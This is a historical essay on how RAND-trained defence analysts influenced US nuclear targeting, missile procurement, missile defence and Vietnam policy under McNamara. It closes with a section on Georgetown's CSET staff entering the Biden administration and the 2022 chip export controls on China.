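Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces instead of its cities. RAND's analysts added that sparing the cities would let the United States keep threatening them. *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's* (Rowen, 1960) set out the idea for Congress's Joint Economic Committee a year before McNamara took office. Rowen is the sole named author, but he credited many of the ideas to Albert Wohlstetter, including the discussion of how to limit damage in a nuclear war. Senator John F. Kennedy sat on the committee, which took no position on the paper.

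Rowen started from the possibility that deterrence would fail, perhaps through haste or by mistake. The number of survivors would then depend on how both sides fought. American forces could attack Soviet bomber bases and missile sites to reduce the number of weapons that reached the United States. As long as they had not already destroyed Soviet cities, they could also threaten those cities to deter the Soviet Union during the war. Rowen described one view in which the "modest but significant" goal was to keep deaths to about 50 million, and hopefully far fewer.

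He admitted several weaknesses. The Soviet Union would probably strike first, and it could protect its forces by hiding, hardening or moving them. Both sides would also have to limit the war. In a footnote he acknowledged a conflict between deterring an attack by threatening awful destruction and sparing enemy cities in the hope of saving one's own.

Rowen wanted enough military force to limit the damage if war came, but he doubted the value of a massive programme to prepare for it. He rejected massive retaliation, Eisenhower's policy of threatening nuclear war over conventional attacks. He also rejected minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping a small force able to destroy some enemy cities, because its supporters assumed that both sides would inevitably attack cities.

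Kaufmann, a political scientist, had come to nuclear strategy as a critic of massive retaliation. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li 2018), an undergraduate thesis that draws on his papers, describes a 1954 essay in which he argued that a threat deters only if the enemy believes that the other side can carry it out, that the harm would outweigh the prize, and that the other side would act. He thought massive retaliation failed this test, partly because the United States had not used nuclear weapons in Korea. His preferred remedy was stronger conventional forces. In Li's account, he was never fully convinced by the nuclear exchanges he helped to plan, although he became a Pentagon consultant in 1961 and went on to work for seven secretaries of defense.

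### From McNamara's list to Ellsberg's draft

Kaufmann briefed McNamara on counterforce early in 1961. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history website, McNamara seized on the proposal because it would give the president flexibility in responding to Soviet moves. He drew up a list of 96 assignments, which became known as the 96 Trombones. The first was to draft a memorandum revising basic national security policy, including its assumptions about counterforce. McNamara gave this assignment to Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary for international security affairs, who passed it to Rowen, who passed it to Ellsberg.

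The website is weak evidence for such a neat chain, but better sources support parts of it. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* reports that Nitze's subordinates pushed the project most aggressively. Burr names Ellsberg, then working in Nitze's office, as the drafter of a memorandum sent to the commanders.

Early in February 1961 Kennedy had also ordered a revision of the August 1959 Basic National Security Policy, the paper that laid down the government's general strategy.

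At each step the assignment went to someone whose views were already known. Nitze had led a transition team that recommended a secure deterrent with "some admixture" of the ability to win a nuclear war. Rowen had published his case for controlled war. Ellsberg was unlikely to defend SIOP-62. UMass Amherst's *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), 1960*, a list he wrote about one of the Joint Chiefs' planning documents, shows that he had been examining war plans before Kennedy took office. According to Bettencourt, in *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements, ca. 1961*, he based his draft on flaws he had learned about while working for RAND.

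On 5 May 1961 McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs about introducing multiple options into plans for general war. Four days later the Chiefs cabled the senior commanders the Pentagon's proposed policy and the memorandum that Ellsberg had drafted for McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017), on Ellsberg's website, lists his draft under 9 May, while the State Department's historians date the Defense Department's draft to 19 May, so there was probably more than one version.

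The papers sent to the commanders called for a wider range of responses to the different forms that a nuclear war could take. McNamara and Gilpatric were particularly interested in four kinds of option:

- holding reserve forces back from the first attack
- avoiding cities, people and centres of government control
- leaving out one or more communist countries
- adjusting the readiness of American forces

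### What became of the policy paper

The Joint Chiefs accepted much of this in principle. Their chairman, Lemnitzer (1961), wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that they agreed the response needed to be better controlled and to cause less destruction unrelated to the purpose of an attack.

The commanders were more cautious, replying that the forces could not yet avoid non-military centres and populations. They said that until American weapons were safe enough from attack to be used in a second strike, planners would have to judge every target by military necessity. The Chiefs and Power also pointed to flexibility in the existing plans, such as the options to exempt particular countries and to recall bombers after launch.

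Officials outside the Pentagon had different complaints. The White House liked the draft's emphasis on flexible response, which then meant responding to Soviet provocations without nuclear weapons at first. But it wanted to consider raising the threshold for nuclear use further, and thought the paper did not deal adequately with the problems of counterforce. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted the paper to recommend more conventional forces. The Chiefs submitted their own draft and warned that too many inhibitions could weaken "the offensive spirit".

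Ellsberg had expected the military to attack his draft and had written a companion paper to explain why war planning needed to change. But McNamara reportedly decided that a finished policy was not worth "six-eight weeks of arguing inside the Pentagon". By then the administration was also dealing with a crisis over Berlin.

The State Department kept trying to write a new policy, and in March 1962 its planning staff, under Walt Rostow, produced a 285-page draft. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, doubted that anyone could get clear presidential approval for something so comprehensive. In January 1963 Kennedy approved the withdrawal of Eisenhower's policy without replacing it. Officials were to look for guidance in existing statements by the president and his cabinet. Rostow was still sponsoring a draft that November.

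Ellsberg's policy paper was not adopted, but several of the options in the May papers still reached the war plan.

### What reached SIOP-63

The Joint Chiefs' guidance for the next plan reached Omaha on 30 October 1961. It divided the targets among three tasks. Task I was to destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, Task II was to attack other military targets outside major cities, and Task III covered military, industrial and government targets in urban areas.

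Five options combined these tasks. Options I and II were for an American pre-emptive strike. Option I covered the first task, and Option II covered the first two. Options III and IV covered the same tasks after tactical warning of a Soviet attack, and Option V covered all three after warning. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* links the five options to McNamara's search for alternatives to attacking cities.

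The table traces three of the four requests from the Pentagon's May 1961 papers to the plan that took effect on 1 August 1962.

| Request, May 1961 | Guidance, October 1961 | SIOP-63, August 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid cities, people and government control centres | Planners had to minimise harm to people and industry in Tasks I and II. Task I excluded national military controls, but Task III included government controls | Commanders could carry out the tasks separately, though fallout still exceeded the Chiefs' limits in some places |
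| Leave out one or more communist countries | Commanders could withhold attacks on China or any Soviet satellite under every task | Commanders could withhold attacks by country |
| Hold back a reserve | Four of the five options kept some forces for later use | Some bombers could be held back, mainly after an American first strike, but no missiles |

The plan included something similar to the fourth request, on readiness, because commanders could launch the alert force alone, however ready the other forces were.

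The provision for sparing other countries changed least, perhaps because SIOP-62 had already allowed it to some extent. The plan to hold missiles in reserve was weakened most, because the United States had so few that the planners needed them all early in the war to attack Soviet nuclear forces.

When the options competed for forces, the guidance also told planners to give priority to Option V, the largest attack, which included the cities. Option III, which would respond to a warning by attacking only enemy nuclear forces, came last, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the Chiefs' chairman, doubted that anyone would ever use it. Planners also had to reserve enough weapons for Task III to do significant damage to 70% of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities, although this figure set the size of the force, not its targets.

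Even so, SIOP-63 differed from what Power would have produced on his own. He thought the old guidance was good enough, and in July 1961 he told the Chiefs that he could go ahead with it if nothing new arrived by 1 August. The Atlantic and Pacific commanders' representatives on his staff objected that the next plan would repeat the defects of the first. But Power ran the staff, and without pressure from Washington he would probably have prevailed.

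That is good evidence that the Pentagon's civilians influenced the plan, because the provisions survived in guidance issued by the Joint Chiefs, who had passed on the commanders' view that the forces could not yet avoid cities. It is weaker evidence that Ellsberg in particular influenced it. Only McNamara had the authority to make the Chiefs take the memorandum seriously, and another member of Nitze's staff might have drafted something similar.

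### Who else wanted it

The Air Force had favoured attacking enemy forces long before 1961. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reproduces a speech Curtis LeMay gave as SAC's commander. LeMay argued that the ability to destroy professional soldiers' nuclear forces was what deterred them. He wanted immediate attacks on 954 targets, including bomber bases, weapons stores and control centres. Kistiakowsky likewise described SIOP-62's targeting as essentially counterforce.

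LeMay, however, did not propose sparing cities to bargain over them. Around the same time, Gerard Smith, a State Department official, warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that successful SAC strikes would kill tens of millions of Russians. RAND's version differed in calling for restraint during the war, including the use of surviving cities to bargain. The reserve was not unique to RAND by the summer of 1961, when the Atlantic command's representative on Power's staff asked for one. He may have taken the idea from the Pentagon's May papers, which had already gone to the senior commanders.

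Kennedy had also wanted alternatives to massive retaliation. As a candidate he had criticised Eisenhower's reliance on it, and he was first drawn to General Maxwell Taylor because Taylor supported flexible response. This helps explain why Kennedy was receptive to McNamara's proposals. It does not explain their details, since he could have had more choices in a crisis by buying more conventional forces, without changing the targets in the SIOP.

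McNamara's own reaction to SIOP-62 is a stronger rival explanation. The plan appalled him when SAC briefed him on it, and he wanted to curb its overkill. Kistiakowsky, the Army and the Navy also complained about the plan, which shows that McNamara didn't need RAND training to object to it. A new secretary who disliked the plan would have looked for a different one whoever was advising him.

A Navy report had suggested that missile submarines might become the central US deterrent. A small submarine force aimed at cities would have been one form of minimum deterrence, which McNamara rejected in a memorandum to Kennedy in September 1961. He argued that attacking Soviet military targets could help limit the damage from a war and end it on acceptable terms, and that minimum deterrence would not protect America's allies. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first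 strike, because he thought it was infeasible and would intensify the arms race.

McNamara wanted American retaliation to strike Soviet forces first and keep some weapons in reserve for later use against other targets, including cities. This was close to the middle position in Rowen's January 1960 paper. McNamara's horror at SIOP-62 explains why he wanted a new plan, and the RAND analysts are the most likely reason he chose this alternative over the Navy's.

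### Athens, Ann Arbor and assured destruction

On 5 May 1962 McNamara explained the strategy to a secret meeting of NATO ministers in Athens. He told them that nuclear superiority and controlled response gave some hope of minimising damage if the United States had to fulfil its pledge to defend them. In June he repeated some of these ideas publicly in Ann Arbor, Michigan. SAC's historians recorded his reasoning that selective American retaliation would give the Soviet Union a reason to distinguish between cities and military forces in its own first strike. They pointed out that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would accept this.

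McNamara was already losing faith in the counterforce strategy when he announced it at Ann Arbor. Before the speech, he wrote on a memorandum that he saw no meaning in a "worsened relative military position" after a nuclear war in which each side could destroy the other's civilisation. In his November 1962 memorandum to Kennedy on strategic forces, he ranked counterforce below a protected force that could survive any attack and destroy Soviet urban society.

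By the end of 1963 McNamara was emphasising "assured destruction", which he defined as the ability to absorb a well-executed surprise attack and then destroy the Soviet government and military controls, along with a large share of the Soviet population and economy. He was still willing to fund some ability to limit damage to the United States, but he refused to seek a full first-strike capability.

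Assured destruction was easier to use in a budget than counterforce. If it takes two American missiles to destroy one Soviet missile site, a counterforce strategy calls for 200 missiles when the Soviet Union has 100 sites and 1,000 when it has 500. The number needed to destroy a fixed set of cities does not rise in the same way, though the United States may need more weapons to ensure that enough survive an attack. A defense secretary trying to refuse the services' requests would naturally prefer a standard that the services could meet.

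McNamara changed his mind while the counterforce analysts were still in place. Hitch and Enthoven held their posts, Kaufmann remained a consultant, and in April 1963 Nitze was still trying to revive the policy paper. Some in the White House had also become sceptical. In February Bundy complained that planners who counted 100 million dead Russians against 30 million dead Americans as a victory were "living in a total dreamland".

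Counterforce did not last long, which suggests that having RAND people in the Pentagon was not enough to keep a doctrine in place. Some of the analysts may also have changed their minds, or helped McNamara change his. Enthoven's staff drafted McNamara's memoranda to the president, and in that role they could supply arguments for more than one strategy.

### Declared doctrine and actual orders

McNamara's declared emphasis had moved from counterforce to assured destruction in little more than a year, but the guidance for SIOP-64 was closely similar to that for SIOP-63, and the forces did not start aiming only at cities in 1963. Assured destruction was a standard for deciding how large the forces should be. McNamara wrote in the same memorandum that it was "not a reflection of our actual targeting doctrine" if deterrence failed.

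In 1964 Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used *Review of the Guidance for the Preparation of SIOP-64* to ask his colleagues whether the plan should direct more effort against urban and industrial targets. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) describes a Joint Staff review from June of that year in which the required damage to the highest-priority nuclear targets was 95%. In its editors' view, officials continued to accept the plan's most destructive options.

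The historian Francis Gavin has argued more broadly that the new strategy changed little. *The Myth of Flexible Response* (Gavin, 2001) makes this case, and his later book, *Nuclear Statecraft*, develops it. By flexible response he meant above all the promise to defend Europe with conventional forces before using nuclear weapons. Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013) debated the book in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*. In Austin Long's summary there, Kennedy's administration never seriously committed itself to a conventional defence because keeping troops in Europe sent so many dollars abroad. It relied, as Eisenhower had, on using nuclear weapons first, and Soviet nuclear forces were among the intended targets.

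Jacques Hymans, who introduced the debate, wrote that if Gavin is right, senior officials cared little about nuclear doctrine, which is probably why they let theorists become so prominent in it. McNamara's quick retreat from counterforce fits that view well.

Much of the response to Gavin was friendly. In Long's view, later administrations' efforts to improve counterforce weapons strengthened Gavin's case, since presidents kept looking for ways to make the threat of first use believable. Hymans noted that all the participants were historians or sympathetic to historians' methods, and invited deterrence theorists to respond. An earlier RAND study, Kugler's *The Great Strategy Debate* (1991), treats the debate over strategy as more substantial. In Kugler's account, the Soviet Union's acquisition of an invulnerable nuclear force compelled NATO to look for a new strategy with stronger conventional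 defences.

Government files also contain evidence that the change was not entirely rhetorical. In February 1961 McNamara asked for money to improve conventional training, readiness and supplies, with the long-range aim of making non-nuclear war the main mission of American forces overseas. The request does not prove that the money achieved its purpose, and Gavin objects that the commitment never became serious. The evidence for a real change is firmer in nuclear planning. Power's staff had to give the same aircraft different targets under different options, and early estimates suggested that the new plan would take twice as long to prepare as the old one. The staff are unlikely to have done this work if the change existed only in speeches.

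A president might not have been able to use the result. SAC's historians counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action in SIOP-63, but they warned that a nuclear attack would probably degrade or destroy the centralised control that selective responses needed. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's former deputy on the planning staff, preferred to trust the commander on the spot to do his best with what he had. Burr concludes that SIOP-63 gave Kennedy and McNamara more options but not the flexibility they thought they needed for anything less than all-out war.

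The plan's structure nevertheless lasted much longer than McNamara's enthusiasm for counterforce. By Burr's account, SIOP-63 decisively shaped American war planning until the mid-1970s. Nixon was the first president to ask directly for limited nuclear options, and they became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

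## Missile numbers, missile defence and Vietnam: how far the analysts' advice decided

The war plan assigned missiles to targets, but the secretary of defense had to decide how many to buy. The biggest purchase was Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos. Enthoven and his analysts spent years calculating what forces of different sizes would destroy, and by the mid-1960s the government had settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Enough of the paperwork survives to compare the analysts' advice with the outcome. Enthoven's office also worked on missile defence. Its role in Vietnam policy is harder to establish, and a strategist outside the government may have had more influence.

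### A thousand Minuteman missiles

Enthoven called the analysts' main argument "flat-of-the-curve". He told American Heritage that a graph of targets destroyed against dollars spent rises at first and then goes nearly flat, because the missiles already bought can cover every target worth hitting.

An invented example shows how quickly the returns from extra missiles fall. Suppose there are 200 targets, and each missile has a 60% chance of destroying its target. Firing one missile at each target will destroy 120 of them on average. A second missile for each will destroy another 48, a third 19 and a fourth 8. The fourth 200 missiles cost as much as the first 200 but destroy about a fifteenth as many targets.

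In September 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended having 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300. Across all long-range nuclear weapons, the Air Force and Navy proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than McNamara's over five years. He wrote that the extra weapons would bring "strongly diminishing returns", destroying very little more.

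The calculation started with a list of Soviet targets from a military study group under Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had struck first, with little warning and a good plan. They chose optimistic, median and pessimistic figures for how many American weapons would survive the attack, work properly and get through Soviet defences. The table gives some of the results for 1967, as the expected percentage of each kind of target destroyed.

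| Target | McNamara's force, median | Services' force, median | McNamara's force, pessimistic | Services' force, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in cities | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Support airfields | 72 | 96 | 7 | 78 |
| Nuclear storage and production | 46 | 79 | 0 | 31 |
| Unprotected intercontinental missile sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
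| Hardened intercontinental missile sites | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

The curve was flat for cities, where the services' force did no additional damage despite having about 1,700 more weapons on alert. It did, however, do considerably more damage to most military targets, especially in the pessimistic case. McNamara considered that case improbable, but several of the gaps are large in the median case too. Military targets also mattered to his own strategy, which at that time still called for hitting Soviet forces before cities. His "very little" was a judgement that destroying the extra targets was not worth $10 billion, which may have been sensible but did not follow from the calculations.

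The table also can't show what extra Minuteman missiles alone would have achieved, because the services' force had more bombers and submarine missiles too.

The Army and Navy helped McNamara resist the Air Force. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 more Minuteman missiles in silos, and McNamara proposed 100. The Army and the Navy each recommended 100 at most. The Navy preferred 160 of its own Polaris missiles, but the Air Force recommended buying none of them. By 11 September the Joint Chiefs had agreed on 300 Minuteman missiles. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay accepted that the Chiefs had agreed on numbers for the year, but he wanted money for parts that took a long time to make, so that the Air Force could still reach its higher goals later.

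The best evidence that the analysis had an effect is a White House staff memorandum of 13 November 1961, which summed up the views of the officials who had reviewed McNamara's budget, including Bundy, Rusk and the science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. According to the memorandum, McNamara's analysis had convinced all the reviewers that the country did not need a larger force than he proposed. The State Department's historians list the document as *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, although it refers to Taylor in the third person.

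Most of the reviewers thought McNamara was asking for too much. The memorandum said the same analysis "also suggests that lower force levels would suffice", particularly in light of newer intelligence estimates. The reviewers asked, for instance, why deterrence needed 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already on order could threaten about 150. They also worried that even McNamara's numbers might take a major effort to sell, because many Americans seemed to believe that security required ever more missiles.

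Ball's (1980) book on Kennedy's missile programme, *Politics and Force Levels*, made the best-known case that the eventual number of missiles was a political settlement between the Air Force and its supporters in Congress on one side and officials who wanted fewer missiles on the other. The changes in the target fit this view. McNamara's 1961 plan had the silo force growing from 900 missiles in 1967 to 1,100 in 1969. In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force, Zuckert (1962), reported to Kennedy that the "present goal" was 800. The 1964 budget approved 950. In November 1965, McNamara's *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* kept the force at a "previously approved level" of 1,000, and a year later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended staying there.

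In those years he also stopped using counterforce as the standard for sizing the force and adopted assured destruction, which should have required fewer missiles. If the number had come from a calculation, it should have fallen.

The State Department's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963) argued in August that a smaller Minuteman force would be enough. In December the budget director made the case to the new president. Gordon (1963), in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, cited McNamara's own latest analysis, which he said "clearly indicates" that the need for any missiles beyond the 950 was questionable. Cutting back would save $571 million in new spending authority in the 1965 budget. The government still bought the other 50.

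So the analysts did not set the figure of 1,000. They probably helped to keep it from going much higher, though a secretary with two services and most of the White House on his side might have managed that without them. Their advice on how to hedge was more distinctive. McNamara approved an additional Minuteman factory that he expected never to use, in case the Soviet force grew faster than the intelligence agencies predicted. Enthoven pointed out that a spare factory was much cheaper than a stock of missiles built against a threat that might never appear. The factory also let McNamara answer anyone who wanted more missiles at once by promising to build them if they became necessary.

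### The joint review of missile defence

In 1961, before he turned against missile defence, McNamara wanted to begin deploying Nike Zeus, an Army system for shooting down incoming missiles, with 12 batteries around six cities for about $3.6 billion. He argued that even a limited system would make Soviet planners less certain, give some protection against an accidental launch, and discourage blackmail by "secondary powers".

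The White House reviewers were unimpressed with Zeus. According to the Taylor memorandum, the Soviet Union could defeat it with decoys and other penetration aids by the time the batteries were ready. The reviewers also expected the programme to grow from six cities to at least 29 cities, 70 batteries and about $15 billion, because no politician could explain to the other cities why they were left undefended.

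The argument was still going a few years later, when McNamara told Enthoven and the secretary of the Army to go through all the calculations together. They were to agree on the numbers or write down exactly where they disagreed, why, and how much difference it made. Enthoven told the LBJ Presidential Library in December 1968 that there seemed to be dozens of disputes at the start, but most turned out not to matter.

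One dispute was over "preferential defence". The Army proposed to place its interceptors where each could protect several cities, wait until Soviet missiles were on their way, and then abandon some cities to defend the rest. In theory this saves more lives, and the two sides argued about it at length. They then calculated the system's effectiveness with and without preferential defence, found little difference, and dropped the subject.

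The assumption that did matter, which the Army had never stated, was that the Soviet Union would not change its forces in response to an American missile defence. The Army's studies took their figures for future Soviet forces from the official intelligence estimates, a respectable source, but those estimates described what the Soviet Union would build if the United States had no missile defence. If the Soviet Union responded by adding warheads and decoys, the system would be ineffective. For example, a defence with 200 interceptors can fire two at each of 100 warheads. If every warhead arrives with nine decoys that look just like it, the same 200 interceptors face 1,000 objects.

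The review therefore produced a table showing how well the system would work if the Soviet Union did nothing and if it reacted in various ways. Enthoven did not think anyone could calculate which was more likely, so McNamara had to judge. Enthoven thought common sense suggested the Soviet Union would react, since an effective American defence would take away its ability to retaliate.

The only account of the review used here is Enthoven's, which he gave while the government was still building a missile defence that he considered a waste if aimed at the Soviet Union. His account is more credible because it credits McNamara, not Enthoven's own staff, with spotting how much the Soviet reaction mattered. But he also said that the point had received very little attention before the review, although the White House staff had raised it in their memorandum to Kennedy in November 1961. The analysts'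 contribution was to make the Army work through the consequences on paper, so that nobody could present the optimistic result without the pessimistic one beside it.

### A speech against missile defence that announced one

The dispute continued despite the calculations. On 6 December 1966 McNamara met President Johnson and the Joint Chiefs and reported that he and the Chiefs had agreed on everything except five major issues. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) lists missile defence first among them.

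In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara argued that the United States should not build a missile defence to protect its cities from a Soviet attack. He said the Soviet Union would build enough additional weapons to cancel the defence, and both countries would spend a great deal of money without becoming safer. Later in the speech, he announced that the United States would build a small missile defence, soon named Sentinel, against a possible attack by China.

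McNamara's case against a large missile defence can be reconciled with the decision to build a small one aimed at China. China would have few missiles for years and would find it harder than the Soviet Union to overwhelm a defence, so the argument that an opponent would react by building more missiles had less force. But McNamara described the grounds for the smaller system as marginal. The usual explanation for the decision is political. The Joint Chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted a missile defence, and Johnson faced an election in 1968 in which Republicans could accuse him of leaving the country undefended. A system aimed at China let him deploy something while McNamara publicly opposed anything larger.

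McNamara already had most of the justification in 1961, years before the joint review, when he defended a limited Zeus deployment partly as protection from lesser nuclear powers and accidents. Enthoven's analysts are therefore unlikely to have given him the idea.

The analysts lost the argument over whether to build a system, but they may have kept it small. Nobody knows whether Johnson would have approved a large one without their advice. Enthoven acknowledged this when he said that refusing a large system had saved many tens of billions of dollars, if one assumed that the government would otherwise have gone ahead. Sentinel soon ran into trouble over its sites too. At a briefing in January 1969, *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, the chairman of a congressional committee that supported the programme said that a number of his colleagues had raised questions about how the Army was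 choosing the sites.

### The analysts and the war in Vietnam

Enthoven and Smith wrote in their 1971 book that the Systems Analysis office had little part in Vietnam until late in the war. Enthoven's other accounts are consistent with this. In 1968, while still in office, he told the LBJ Presidential Library that analysis was hardly used in military operations and should be used much more. He said his own work was about forces several years in the future, and that he had never been close to the handling of crises. In the 1980s he recalled that General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, had no interest in a hard-headed study of which operations worked.

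The office did some work on the war. In 1966 Enthoven was flying to the Pacific command's headquarters in Hawaii about once a month with Paul Ignatius, the assistant secretary for logistics, to check whether factories were making enough conventional bombs for the war. Their reviews dealt with supply rather than with what the bombing achieved.

Enthoven also remembered a lunch, probably in 1967, at which Johnson asked a group of young officials with doctorates why intellectuals disliked him. Enthoven answered that the main reason was Vietnam and that the president should explain the war better. Johnson then described the White House debate over an earlier pause in the bombing, including everyone's arguments. The account impressed Enthoven, who was hearing about the debate afterwards, as a lunch guest.

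The two former officials' claim that they were not involved in the war is probably true of their office. It needs some caution, because by 1971 few people wanted credit for the war. But Enthoven did not usually play down his office's influence, and in 1968 he presented its absence from military operations as a failing to correct.

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had spent time at RAND, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country can use force to bargain. The damage already done matters less, he thought, than the enemy's expectation of further damage, which it can avoid by giving way. A bombing campaign that starts small and grows looks like an application of this theory. Schelling's friend John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, became assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs in 1964 and one of McNamara's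 closest advisers on Vietnam.

The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that McNaughton asked Schelling what bombing North Vietnam might accomplish, and that the two men struggled to think of anything it could make the North stop doing. Schelling did advise, Kaplan writes, that if bombing had not worked within about three weeks, it never would. The sustained campaign began in March 1965 and lasted more than three years.

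This evidence is thin for such a large claim, because it depends heavily on later recollection and McNaughton, who died in a plane crash in 1967, never gave his own version. If the story is accurate, a friendship gave a theorist access to an official at the right moment, but the government ignored the most specific thing the theorist said.

Officials could have got the idea of gradual pressure from sources other than Schelling. The historian Bruce Kuklick, whose book *Blind Oracles* appeared in 2006, thinks they took it from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to a review of the book in Origins, Kennedy's advisers misread the crisis as a victory for graduated escalation and applied it in Vietnam, where the circumstances were different.

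McMaster, in *Dereliction of duty*, attributes the decisions on Vietnam mainly to Johnson's domestic politics. By his account, Pentagon war games tested "graduated pressure" before the war escalated and ended in stalemate, but McNamara suppressed the warnings because Johnson wanted Vietnam kept quiet until he had won the 1964 election and passed his social programmes. McMaster says the Joint Chiefs also disregarded their own warnings and went along with the gradual approach, hoping to get a huge force in the end.

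The results soon resembled those of the games. The Defense Department's history, excerpted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, records that the air strikes and the arrival of American ground troops in spring 1965 brought no immediate turnabout in South Vietnam's security. McNamara's influence on the war declined after a later bombing pause failed, according to *‘I Made Mistakes’* (2019), and Johnson began to overrule him. Enthoven's power came from McNamara, so better analysis from Enthoven's office in those years would have had a less influential backer.

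### Kuklick's case against the defence intellectuals

Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* that strategists mostly gave politicians reasons for decisions they had already made, and later gave them excuses. Robert Heineman, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, reports several of Kuklick's examples. Scholars from Harvard and RAND hurried to describe the Cuban crisis as a triumph of rational policymaking, while the former secretary of state Dean Acheson credited "plain dumb luck". Theories about Vietnam each lasted about a year, and Rusk and Bundy had little use for any of them. When the policies failed, scholars at Harvard's new school of government blamed bureaucratic infighting and did not question the policymakers' ideas.

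Kuklick also notes that Eisenhower arrived at a clear strategy without RAND's help, and that the Air Force of the 1950s generally ignored RAND's analysts unless they justified a bigger budget. He still wants experts in government, because the alternative is leaving decisions to "habit, authority, or chance", but he wants them to be humbler.

The Minuteman decision only partly supports him. Calculations did lend authority to a number that politics had shaped. But anyone with access to the calculations could use them, and Gordon used McNamara's analysis to argue against McNamara's own programme. Kuklick's view that RAND's scholars argued for more support for the Air Force, their main funder, doesn't fit 1961 either. Once they worked for McNamara, RAND's economists supplied the case for giving the Air Force fewer than half the missiles it wanted. Enthoven told American Heritage that the change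 surprised both sides. At RAND the analysts had been free to disagree with the Air Force and had done so in confidence, but now they were advising the man who controlled its budget.

On missile defence, the analysts argued against what the president eventually did. Kuklick is right that politics prevailed, but in this case the experts lost and had not supplied a justification for the winners' policy.

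Vietnam fits Kuklick's thesis best, at least as far as Schelling is concerned. The government kept the part of Schelling's theory that made limited bombing sound purposeful and ignored the part that would have ended it within a month. But Kuklick also seems to claim that theories caused the escalation by leading officials to repeat the supposed lesson of Cuba, which can't be true if theories only justified decisions that politicians had made for other reasons. Heineman's summary has the same problem, since it describes the theories as both legitimising the war and hiding reality from the people running it. A theory could do both at different stages, but it would then have had some influence.

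Neither reviewer presses this point. Heineman is almost entirely favourable, and the Origins reviewer complains only that the book moves slowly when it explains theoretical concepts. Their summaries dwell on crises, wars and grand strategy, where a president's own judgement matters most. Enthoven's staff worked mostly on annual weapons purchases, for which a secretary of defense needed numbers and had to defend them to people who could check his sums.

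## Georgetown's technology think tank and the controls on chip exports to China

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, studies what artificial intelligence, computer chips and similar technologies mean for national security. After President Biden took office in 2021, at least four of its staff went to work for his administration. In October 2022 the administration barred companies from selling China the best chips for AI and much of the machinery for making them.

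CSET's researchers had already written about using chips as leverage over China, but the paper that set out CSET's recommendations on chips had advised the government to keep allowing ordinary commercial sales. The controls therefore do not seem to be a simple case of analysts taking office and enacting the policy they had recommended.

### From Georgetown to the White House

CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the American intelligence services. Almost all of its money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET announced the White House appointments of Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. IFP, the think tank where Saif Khan now works, lists the posts he held.

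| | Work at CSET | Posts under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | March 2021 to June 2022: technology coordinator on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), and a deputy director of the White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow, 2019 to 2021 | From 2021: NSC senior director for technology and national security; later coordinator |
| Ben Buchanan | Director of the CyberAI project | From 2021: White House adviser on technology; later special adviser on AI |
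| Saif Khan | Research fellow | From 2021: NSC director for technology and national security; later counsellor to the secretary of commerce |

Chhabra might have got his job without CSET, because a Democratic White House would have known him anyway. He had served on President Obama's NSC staff from 2015 to 2017 and written speeches for a secretary of defense, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*.

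Chris McGuire, who worked closely with Chhabra on the chip controls, was a State Department official who had directed research for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up to advise it. Matheny, of the Georgetown think tank, was also a member of the commission.

### Buchanan's appointment and CSET's donor

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny hired Buchanan on an IPA assignment, which lets a university lend an employee to the government, and asked him to help write the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month. So the donor's money did not pay for his White House work, though it had presumably paid for much of the research that made him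 a candidate for the job.

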